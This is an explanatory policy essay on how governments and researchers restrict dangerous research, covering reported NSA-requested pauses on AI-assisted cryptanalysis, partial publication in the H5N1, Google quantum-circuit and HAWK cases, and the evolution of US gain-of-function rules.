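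The following week, on 2 December, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed different findings, which remain secret, affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat", and they did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. On the same day the NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the call. A cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

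The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, followed on 3 December with a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) that NIST did not name any affected algorithm either, and that its confidence seems to concern only the lattice research, which was already public.

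On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

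The companies defended testing without mentioning a pause in research. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### The reported pauses

Everything known about a pause comes from journalists, who rely almost entirely on unnamed sources. The first reports came from The Information, which wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had held back from possible breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop such research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Times also reported that the agency wanted any remaining work confined to a small team that coordinated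 closely with it.

Two fuller accounts appeared on 6 December. VandeHei (2026) wrote in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the arrangement was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". According to the text that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

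Reuters had two anonymous sources, who said that all three companies had paused. Its report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), dates Google's standstill to November. One of the sources said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. The sources also described rules that the NSA had drafted and shown to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
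- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-assisted codebreaking.

Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), published by The Next Web, repeats the story but notes that The Next Web had not verified it. The reports with direct sources describe a request, while some other accounts use stronger terms. Soghoian writes that the NSA "shut down" the research, and Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the agency directed the companies to limit it.

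The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). This does not contradict the specific claims, because an agency could ask for a pause in one sensitive field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

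The best on-the-record support comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about how people do this work and "who sees what when". Altman did not confirm a pause, but the remark makes little sense unless officials had claimed some authority over the research. So it is fairly safe to conclude that the government asked for restraint and that at least some companies agreed. The terms are much less certain, and the account of the draft rules comes from two anonymous people.

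### Should the NSA decide?

Altman called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case", because the government has such a strong interest in it. The case for deferring to the government is stronger than it was in 1981. The companies say they have found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on, so officials need not guess where the research might lead. The post-quantum standards already provide a defence, but it takes time to install, and keeping the findings secret until then would help protect systems that still use the weaker encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

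Stopping the research itself is harder to justify. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding flaws would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. People come to trust encryption when it withstands attempts to break it. The government is now urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards quickly, and a broad pause could stop some of the best available tests of them. Anthropic's lattice research was such a test, and the company said the result lowered its long-term confidence in part of the mathematics.

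Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would carry on: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, even a pause that worked perfectly would use up much of the American lead. But the 90-day estimate is for general ability, and a rival would still have to choose to look for the same weaknesses. The government made that search more attractive on 2 December by announcing that weaknesses exist.

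Critics also doubt that the NSA is the right judge. It benefits from weaknesses in other countries' encryption, so it has a reason to keep secret some flaws that a purely defensive agency would want to fix. Castro recalls that the Snowden leaks of 2013 showed the NSA secretly influencing a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. He adds that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the government's Clipper chip. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on the matter, and wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk.

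### The two arrangements compared

| | 1981 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None; authors could ignore any request | None made public |
| Participants | A few dozen academic researchers | Three companies, according to Reuters |
| What the NSA asked for | Finished manuscripts | A pause in research, with clearances and a first look under consideration |
| Transparency | Published terms and a published dissent | No published terms; accounts from anonymous sources |
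| Appeal | A five-person committee, with the author free to publish anyway | None known |

The 2026 arrangement is more powerful because it has few participants. In 1981 the NSA had to persuade each author, and any of them could publish anyway. A company can tell its whole staff to stop publishing, and the First Amendment does not prevent it from keeping its own results secret. An agreement with three companies can therefore give the agency control over publication that it would probably struggle to win in court.

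The companies also brought the NSA the kind of discovery that, in 1982, it had feared it would miss. They say they did so before publishing anything, and apparently without any formal scheme. They had their own reasons, since they depend on the same encryption as everyone else. A fourth company, or a university group with a good enough model, might not do the same.

A clearance requirement would fundamentally change the arrangement. Companies usually need clearances for staff who do sensitive government work, and Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. To classify a company's own mathematics, officials would probably need either a contract that gives the government some control of the work or a new law. Davida feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. That did not happen to academic papers in the 1980s, but the draft rules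 would come close to compulsory review.

Foreign cryptographers and academics have the most to lose, and they have not agreed to anything. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and then lose the right to read it. Democracy Now! reports that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research. In 1981 an author who thought the NSA was wrong could take the manuscript to the committee or publish it anyway. An academic whose AI tool refuses a question about encryption has no government decision to appeal, because the refusal comes from a company applying its own terms of use.

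## Publishing a result while withholding the method

*Partial publication* means announcing a result, sometimes with evidence that it is true, while withholding the details that would let someone repeat it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in cryptography but withheld their methods. Partial publication doesn't require a law, because authors and their employers can choose it themselves.

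Partial publication has to warn the people at risk and let others check the claim, while keeping the method from imitators. These aims conflict because scientists normally check a claim by reading the method or repeating the work, and some defenders need the details to protect anyone. Somebody then has to decide who may see the details.

### The bird flu papers

Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, like Ron Fouchier's, made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets. Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*, and Fouchier's paper went to *Science*. The US government had helped fund both projects, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts.

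In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government passed this nonbinding request on to the authors and editors. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Health agencies in countries where H5N1 was circulating needed the details to look for the same genetic changes in samples from birds and patients.

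The government never found a workable way to share the details. Officials would have had to choose which laboratories around the world qualified, then stop them from passing the information on. Under American export law, the researchers could also have lost the fundamental research exclusion by accepting the cuts, and they might then have needed a licence to send the missing pages abroad. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly influenza experts, who concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would do more for public health than publishing parts of them quickly.

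The board met again at the end of March, read revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted an export licence. Meanwhile, American policy moved towards reviewing such experiments before they begin.

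The plan failed because of the sharing problem, so nobody learned whether redaction would have hindered someone trying to repeat the work. Kawaoka argued at the time that it would not, because enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus. Six people, a third of those voting, voted against Fouchier's paper because they still thought the details were worth protecting.

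### Google's hidden circuits

A large quantum computer could break some kinds of cryptography, including elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, private messages and most cryptocurrencies. Nobody has such a machine yet. Google's best processor has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

On 31 March 2026 Google's quantum computing group published an estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a common form of elliptic curve cryptography in minutes (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). This is nearly a twentyfold reduction from the earlier estimate of about 9 million, but that estimate assumed a different kind of hardware, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Part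 of the reduction came from better *circuits*, the sequences of operations that the computer would carry out. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, estimates that the better circuits reduced both the number of operations and the number of error-corrected qubits by a factor of two to three. Each error-corrected qubit requires many physical qubits.

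Google had published its earlier circuits for breaking RSA, another common cryptographic system, in full. This time it withheld the new circuits and published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Google wrote a program that takes a circuit as a secret input, tests it on about 9,000 random cases and measures its size. Anyone can check the proof, which shows that the program ran and that Google's circuit passed.

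The proof covered only the most resource-intensive step of the calculation. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also depended on assumptions about future hardware, which the paper disclosed.

Babbush and colleagues wanted to make public the resources an attack would need, because people who overestimate them may put off replacing their cryptography. They compared their approach with *responsible disclosure*, the usual practice for software flaws, in which the finder gives the maker time to fix the product before telling the public. For software, that delay is usually a few months, but replacing the cryptography of a whole currency takes far longer, and some of it may never be replaced. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are held in an old format that exposes them to this attack, and if the owners have lost their keys, nobody can move the coins to safety.

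*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) reported that Google discussed the disclosure with the US government beforehand and urged other research teams to adopt the same approach. Craig Gidney, who found the improved circuits about a year before the paper appeared, had planned to publish them as usual. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes the proof as a compromise after other people questioned whether publishing was wise. Gidney thought it unlikely but possible that codebreaking quantum computers would exist within years, in which case some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time.

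### A forged proof and an open copy

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's original software accepted. The proof was for a circuit that supposedly beat Google's on every measure and never used the most resource-intensive type of operation, which Google's circuits needed more than two million times. Trail of Bits had no such circuit. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm exploited bugs in Google's checking program. Nobody could have told the forgery from a genuine proof by examining it.

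Google corrected the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Until then, however, its proof was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a dishonest team could have produced one for a false claim. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs shift trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. The firm found the bugs only because Google had released its checking program with thorough instructions. If a research group hid its checking program as well, outsiders would have more difficulty finding errors and less reason to believe the result.

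The circuits stayed secret for about two months. At the start of June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published a complete design that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Schrottenloher also released the code so that the result would be fully reproducible, as earlier work in the field had been.

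Google had already published the main idea four months before the proof appeared, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. The idea was a more efficient way to do a common calculation. Gidney knew that anyone who read the team's earlier papers could work out the rest, and had not expected the secret to last the year. Circuits for different purposes share many parts, so an improvement to one tends to improve others. To protect the codebreaking result, Google would have had to withhold research that was not about codebreaking. Anyone who wants to withhold upstream research faces the same difficulty, because such research spreads through its other uses.

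Physics World reported that the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson and the physicist Hengyun Zhou had both suggested that once people knew a smaller circuit existed, they might soon find it themselves. Two days after the announcement, Marcel Tiepelt guessed in a cryptography forum post, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), that Google had used optimisations similar to those in a published paper on RSA.

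The announcement also led directly to a public contest to design better circuits, in which more than a hundred people took part with the help of AI agents. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, scored each entry by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of resource-intensive operations. By 26 July the best score was more than 50% below Google's, but the comparison is rough because the contest task differed somewhat. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, one of the contest's organisers, also co-wrote the Google paper that had withheld the circuits.

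Google's approach kept the method from others for only two months, which is very little time when replacing vulnerable cryptography takes years. Google's own deadline for doing so is 2029. The warning was useful, but Schrottenloher's open design supported Google's figures better than the proof had, because other experts could read it. Gidney now thinks such proofs have negligible benefits and concludes, "We should just publish openly."

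Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, was reminded of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. They hid more than Google did. They gave their result to the British government in secret, so potential imitators did not learn that the calculation existed. Google could not keep its result secret and also warn the owners of cryptocurrency.

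### HAWK

Four months after Google withheld its circuits, Anthropic published the full details of an attack on HAWK, which uses another kind of cryptography. HAWK was a proposed post-quantum *digital signature scheme*, a way to prove that a message or program comes from the person who claims to have sent it. NIST had moved HAWK into the third round of a competition for new standards in May 2026 and encouraged more analysis of the mathematical assumptions behind it, according to a NIST report quoted in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

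Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Anthropic announced the result on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and two of its researchers, Straznickas and Weis (2026), posted the technical paper on a public archive. The company also released working code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the code broke a deliberately small version of HAWK, which the designers had provided as a target, in an expected time of under four hours on one large server.

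The attack was impractical against the versions of HAWK proposed for real use. For the smaller of these, Anthropic estimated that it cut the number of operations needed from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. Doubling the key sizes would have restored HAWK's strength, as Green (2026) explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, but it would have sacrificed the efficiency that was the reason for choosing the scheme. On 29 July the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK, and NIST marked it as withdrawn.

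Anthropic had already told the scheme's designers, the people most directly affected, and they had helped verify the result before the announcement. The scheme had no users, so hiding the method from everyone else would not have protected any. It would have made it harder for other cryptographers to learn from the mistake or check whether the attack extended to related schemes.

Secrecy might not have lasted anyway. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Daan van Gent, who had worked on an earlier attack, thought only one modest step had been missing. The human researcher's results came after Anthropic's announcement, so it is unclear how soon they would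 have appeared without it.

### When withholding is worth the trouble

Withholding a method helps defenders most when they can replace what is at risk but need time to do it. HAWK's designers needed a day, because no one depended on the scheme. Replacements for elliptic curve cryptography exist, but installing them takes years, and some old bitcoins will never be moved. People cannot replace the lungs that a new influenza virus would infect, so they can only prepare with surveillance, vaccines and drugs, and much of that preparation may depend on the details that redaction removes.

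The announcement itself may also give imitators most of what they need. Google's announcement revealed that a much smaller circuit existed and how small it was, and other researchers already had the published tools to find it. Withholding the rest gains little in such a case. Other virologists likewise learned from Fouchier's conference talk that the experiment could succeed, but they would still have needed live virus, animals and a suitable laboratory.

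Results published without their methods are easiest to check in mathematics and computing. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden circuit works because a program can test the circuit. No program can test whether a virus spreads between ferrets, so if the methods had been withheld, outside scientists would have had to either trust the few people who had read the full papers or repeat a dangerous experiment. Even in cryptography, checking a result can take a long time when the method is available. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a result on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES, which the company published alongside the HAWK attack.

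The case for withholding is therefore stronger for the December weaknesses than for HAWK, which was a good candidate for full publication. But Anthropic and OpenAI published no proof with their December statement, so outsiders have to take the companies' and the government's word that the weaknesses are real.

Withholding also needs an end date. Trail of Bits points out that software companies usually release the details of a flaw about 30 days after a fix becomes available, which lets defenders study it, and that a zero-knowledge proof can't replace that release. A company can tie the date to the replacement of old cryptography. For the bird flu papers there was no such date, because no single vaccine or other measure would have made the details safe to release.

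## Defining dangerous research by its expected outcome: gain-of-function rules

American officials reviewed the H5N1 bird flu papers after the experiments were over, when they could influence only publication. Since then the US government has tried to review risky biology experiments before they begin. It pays for much of this research, so it can refuse to fund an experiment instead of forbidding speech. But officials need a definition of dangerous research that they can apply to an experiment before it is done.

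The simplest definition of dangerous research is work with any agent on a list of named pathogens and toxins. Laboratories can apply it easily because they know which agents they hold. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents, uses such a list. But this definition includes harmless work on listed pathogens and misses dangerous work on unlisted ones.

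A *list of experiment types* covers things researchers might do to any pathogen, such as making it resistant to drugs. An *outcome-based definition* covers every project that someone can reasonably expect to produce a dangerous result, whatever the pathogen or technique. This definition comes closest to what people are worried about, but someone has to predict the result. Experiment lists also depend on prediction, because they mostly name experiments by their results. For example, deciding whether an experiment belongs under "making a vaccine ineffective" requires some idea of how it will turn out.

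American policy has combined these definitions in several ways since 2004.

| Scheme | What triggers review | Who reviews | What can follow | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 (a proposal) | Seven types of experiment | University biosafety committees, with a national committee for hard cases | Advice to the researchers | Laboratories outside federal rules on genetic engineering |
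| Dual-use policy, 2012 | One of 15 agents or toxins, plus one of seven expected effects | Funding agencies, and later universities too | A plan to reduce the risk, or loss of funding | Every unlisted agent |
| Framework of 2017 | An expectation that the research will create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | A health department panel, if the funding agency refers the project | A nonbinding recommendation on funding | Vaccine development, surveillance and work the department does not fund |
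| Policy of 2024 (never took effect) | A longer agent list plus expected effects, or an expected rise in pandemic potential | The researcher, the institution and the funding agency, with a higher review for pandemic risks | Conditions on funding, or refusal | Institutions without federal funding |
| Policy of July 2026 | One of seven outcomes in any harmful biological agent, plus serious consequences for society | The researcher, the institution, the funding agency and a new federal review body | A ban on federal funding, or funding for a modified project | Institutions without federal funding, and most purely computational work |

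### From lists to predictions, 2004 to 2024

The Fink report is named after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired a National Research Council committee on biotechnology and terrorism. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be discussed before anyone did them, including work that would make a pathogen more virulent or let it infect new species. It wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, through universities' existing genetic engineering committees. It also proposed a national advisory board, which the government created and later asked to review the bird flu papers.

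The dual-use policy came out in March 2012, while that board was reconsidering its advice on those papers. It covered *dual-use research of concern*, life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Few projects qualified, because a project needed both a listed agent and an expected effect. The list left out the coronavirus that causes SARS, which had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003.

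In October 2014 the US government stopped relying on that list for the viruses that worried it most. It paused funding for research that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, according to the *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. MPR News reported in *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) that officials would not fund new studies of this kind and had asked scientists with studies under way to stop voluntarily.

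Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause lasted three years and stopped 21 publicly funded projects. The NIH could make exceptions for work that public health or national security urgently needed, and it eventually exempted ten of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS. So the government decided it wanted almost half the projects that met the definition. Officials used the pause to consult their advisory board and others on the risks and benefits, so the exemptions don't make it a mistake. But they suggest that a project's expected outcome is a better reason to look closely at it than to stop it.

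The framework that ended the pause in December 2017 applied to *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread easily among people and make many of them seriously ill, and an enhanced one has been made more transmissible or virulent in a laboratory. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, gives the virus that causes COVID-19 as an example of a pandemic pathogen. The framework had no list of agents, so it could cover a virus nobody had yet discovered. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, some experts who welcomed the framework complained that it did not explain how researchers should report their findings responsibly in journals.

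In just over five years, the review panel considered only three proposals, all from the NIH, and its advice did not bind the agency, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Such research may be rare, but the funding agency also decided which proposals to send, and it had no guidance on how likely an outcome had to be before a scientist could "reasonably anticipate" it. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* reports that GAO recommended that the health department write a standard for the phrase.

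The best-known dispute over the definition concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the NIH funded gain-of-function work there on SARS-like coronaviruses even during the pause, and that the panel never reviewed it after 2017. NIH officials long maintained that the work did not meet the government's definition. The panel could not settle the dispute because it saw only the projects the NIH sent it.

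The framework also did not cover work without federal funding. When Boston University was criticized in 2022 for an experiment with the COVID-19 virus, its officials replied that the rules did not apply because the government had not funded the study, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

The 2024 policy was meant to fix several of these faults. It required researchers and institutions to screen their own projects first, extended the agent list, and kept an outcome-based category for pathogens with pandemic potential. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime advocate of stricter control, gave it an A minus and called it "a lot clearer" than the earlier guidance. His main complaint was that the government would not publish details of the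 research it evaluated. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who has often warned against impeding useful virus research, was also fairly optimistic but thought much would depend on how officials interpreted the policy. The next administration shelved it before they had to do so.

### The suspensions of 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025, called for a replacement policy within months. It defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes. Federal agencies were to suspend funding for such research until the new policy was ready.

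NIH stopped considering new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the May 2025 executive order restricting it. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end its support for such projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, suspend the rest, and accept no requests for exceptions. The institutions it funded had twelve days to search their own work for projects the agency had missed.

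In July the NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025) counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. The group campaigns for research on the disease, which killed 1.3 million people the year before. Twelve of the 22 were suspended because of the outcome that covers resistance to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium becomes resistant to antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

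The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) made the same complaint in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations. It wrote that the stop-work orders covered experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years.

Critics of gain-of-function research, by contrast, thought the list left out too many projects. Britschgi reports that almost none of the suspended projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of such research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have stopped. He accused NIH programme officers of having "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting those projects.

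OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post with the NIH's own account. The director's office had asked the NIH's infectious disease institute for every project that might fall under the definition. The institute's staff drew up a list, then removed projects they judged not to be dangerous. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had considered safe.

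The staff, their director's office and an outside expert applied the same seven outcomes and came to very different conclusions. Office politics probably explains some of the disagreement, since Ebright and the NIH leadership both accused the staff of obstruction. But if specialists using a definition suspend tuberculosis studies and pass over bird flu, the results depend heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. The 2014 pause named three viruses, which at least limited the argument to them.

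The suspensions under the order lasted much longer than planned. The White House missed its deadline of early September 2025 and published the new policy in late July 2026. Even then, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that all work identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had written its detailed requirements.

### The seven outcomes of the July 2026 policy

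The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2012, 2017 and 2024 policies. It applies to research on a biological agent that would do any of the following:

1. make the agent more harmful, which includes creating *mirror organisms*, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules
2. disrupt a useful immune response or make an immunisation less effective
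3. make the agent resist useful preventive measures or treatments, or help it evade detection
4. make the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. change which hosts or tissues it infects
6. make a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. create or recreate an eradicated or extinct agent

These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main change is that the list of 15 agents is gone. A *biological agent* can now be any microorganism or infectious material, or a component of one, that can cause disease or other harm in any living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

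Almost any microbiology laboratory works with such agents, so the policy relies mostly on a second condition to narrow its scope. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. An *information hazard*, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm, can also count.

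How likely the outcome has to be determines what happens to a project:

- The policy bans federal funding if the research seeks the outcome, achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. The executive order had covered only the first two.
- If the research "could potentially" lead to the outcome, the government may fund it after an independent review. Experts must generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood".
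- If experts consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, the project is in neither category.

The policy gives no figures for any of these terms. Two reviewers might agree that a project has a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether to ban it, because one calls 10% substantial and the other calls it non-trivial. GAO's 2023 complaint about "reasonably anticipated" also applies to the new terms, which matter more because a project that meets the definition now gets no federal money, whereas under the 2017 framework it got an extra review.

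The policy is also slightly inconsistent about benefits. Its opening section describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance". But under a footnote to the definition, readers should weigh the research's possible harm against any help it would give to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines. A reviewer who followed the footnote could conclude that a risky vaccine study was not dangerous gain-of-function research.

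### Who decides, and what happens to people who get it wrong

The scientist who leads a project must decide whether it meets the definition and attest to that decision in writing before applying for federal money. If the project might meet it, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. A designated official there certifies every application. The funding agency then checks the attestation and sends potentially dangerous projects to a single new government review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days.

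The review body's job is to stop banned research from being approved. Applicants must show how they will change the experiment to prevent the dangerous outcome, and the policy states that their plan is not a way to get permission for research that would produce it. Agency heads can request a faster review, within 30 days, during a declared health or agricultural emergency or for work critical to national security. According to Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised the NIH on drafts in 2025, officials had argued over whether parts of the government could bypass the process on national security grounds. The published policy gives them a faster review but no explicit waiver.

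The new body only partly addresses the main criticism of the 2017 framework. It can audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared harmless, so a funding agency can no longer avoid outside review of a project just by not referring it. It must publish its members' names and an annual report. But the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and its recommendation goes back to the agency that wants to fund the work. Britschgi notes that many biosafety advocates want an overseer outside the department that funds the research, which would require an act of Congress.

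An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Funding agreements must also describe compliance as "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that act, people who knowingly make false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, so a researcher who knowingly gives a false attestation risks that penalty as well as the grant.

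### Abroad, in private and on a computer

The rules on foreign research are much less selective than the seven outcomes. Federal agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern. The government is to publish a list of these. In other countries, research that could reasonably pose a threat may go ahead if the funding agency finds local oversight adequate. A list of countries has the advantage that officials can apply it without predicting an experiment's outcome, but like a list of agents, it stops safe work along with dangerous work.

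The policy's requirements cover privately funded research only at institutions that also take federal life-science money. These institutions must check all their projects, regardless of who funds them, and report any potential or actual dangerous gain-of-function research to their main funding agency every year. The policy "strongly" encourages them to prevent such research but does not forbid it if it is privately funded. It only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for government money.

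A company that never seeks a federal grant or contract can ignore the gain-of-function rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security, though the rules on select agents are a partial exception. The White House acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that stopping all such research by Americans would take new legislation, and it has asked a working group to explore the options.

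Purely computational research is mostly exempt as well. Someone may use software, including AI, to design a new pathogen without breaking the ban, unless an entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes making the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI. The policy gives this group no stated power to stop a project.

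Drawing the line at the laboratory makes some sense, because a design cannot infect anyone, and turning it into a living organism takes materials, equipment and skill that officials can try to control. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA online to screen their orders and keep records. They argued that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. If they are right, exempting computational work means relying much more on controls on physical materials.

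### The case for a ban and the case against

The argument for strict rules starts from the size of the possible disaster. Ebright thinks an accident with an enhanced virus could kill tens of millions of people. If so, even a very small probability matters. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of causing ten million deaths would kill ten people on average. Unlike ordinary laboratory hazards, an infection can spread to people who have no connection with the laboratory and never agreed to the risk. Critics of the research also doubt its benefits. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, said in 2025 that it "does not protect us from pandemics". In *Announcement* (2026), his statement on the new policy, he called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

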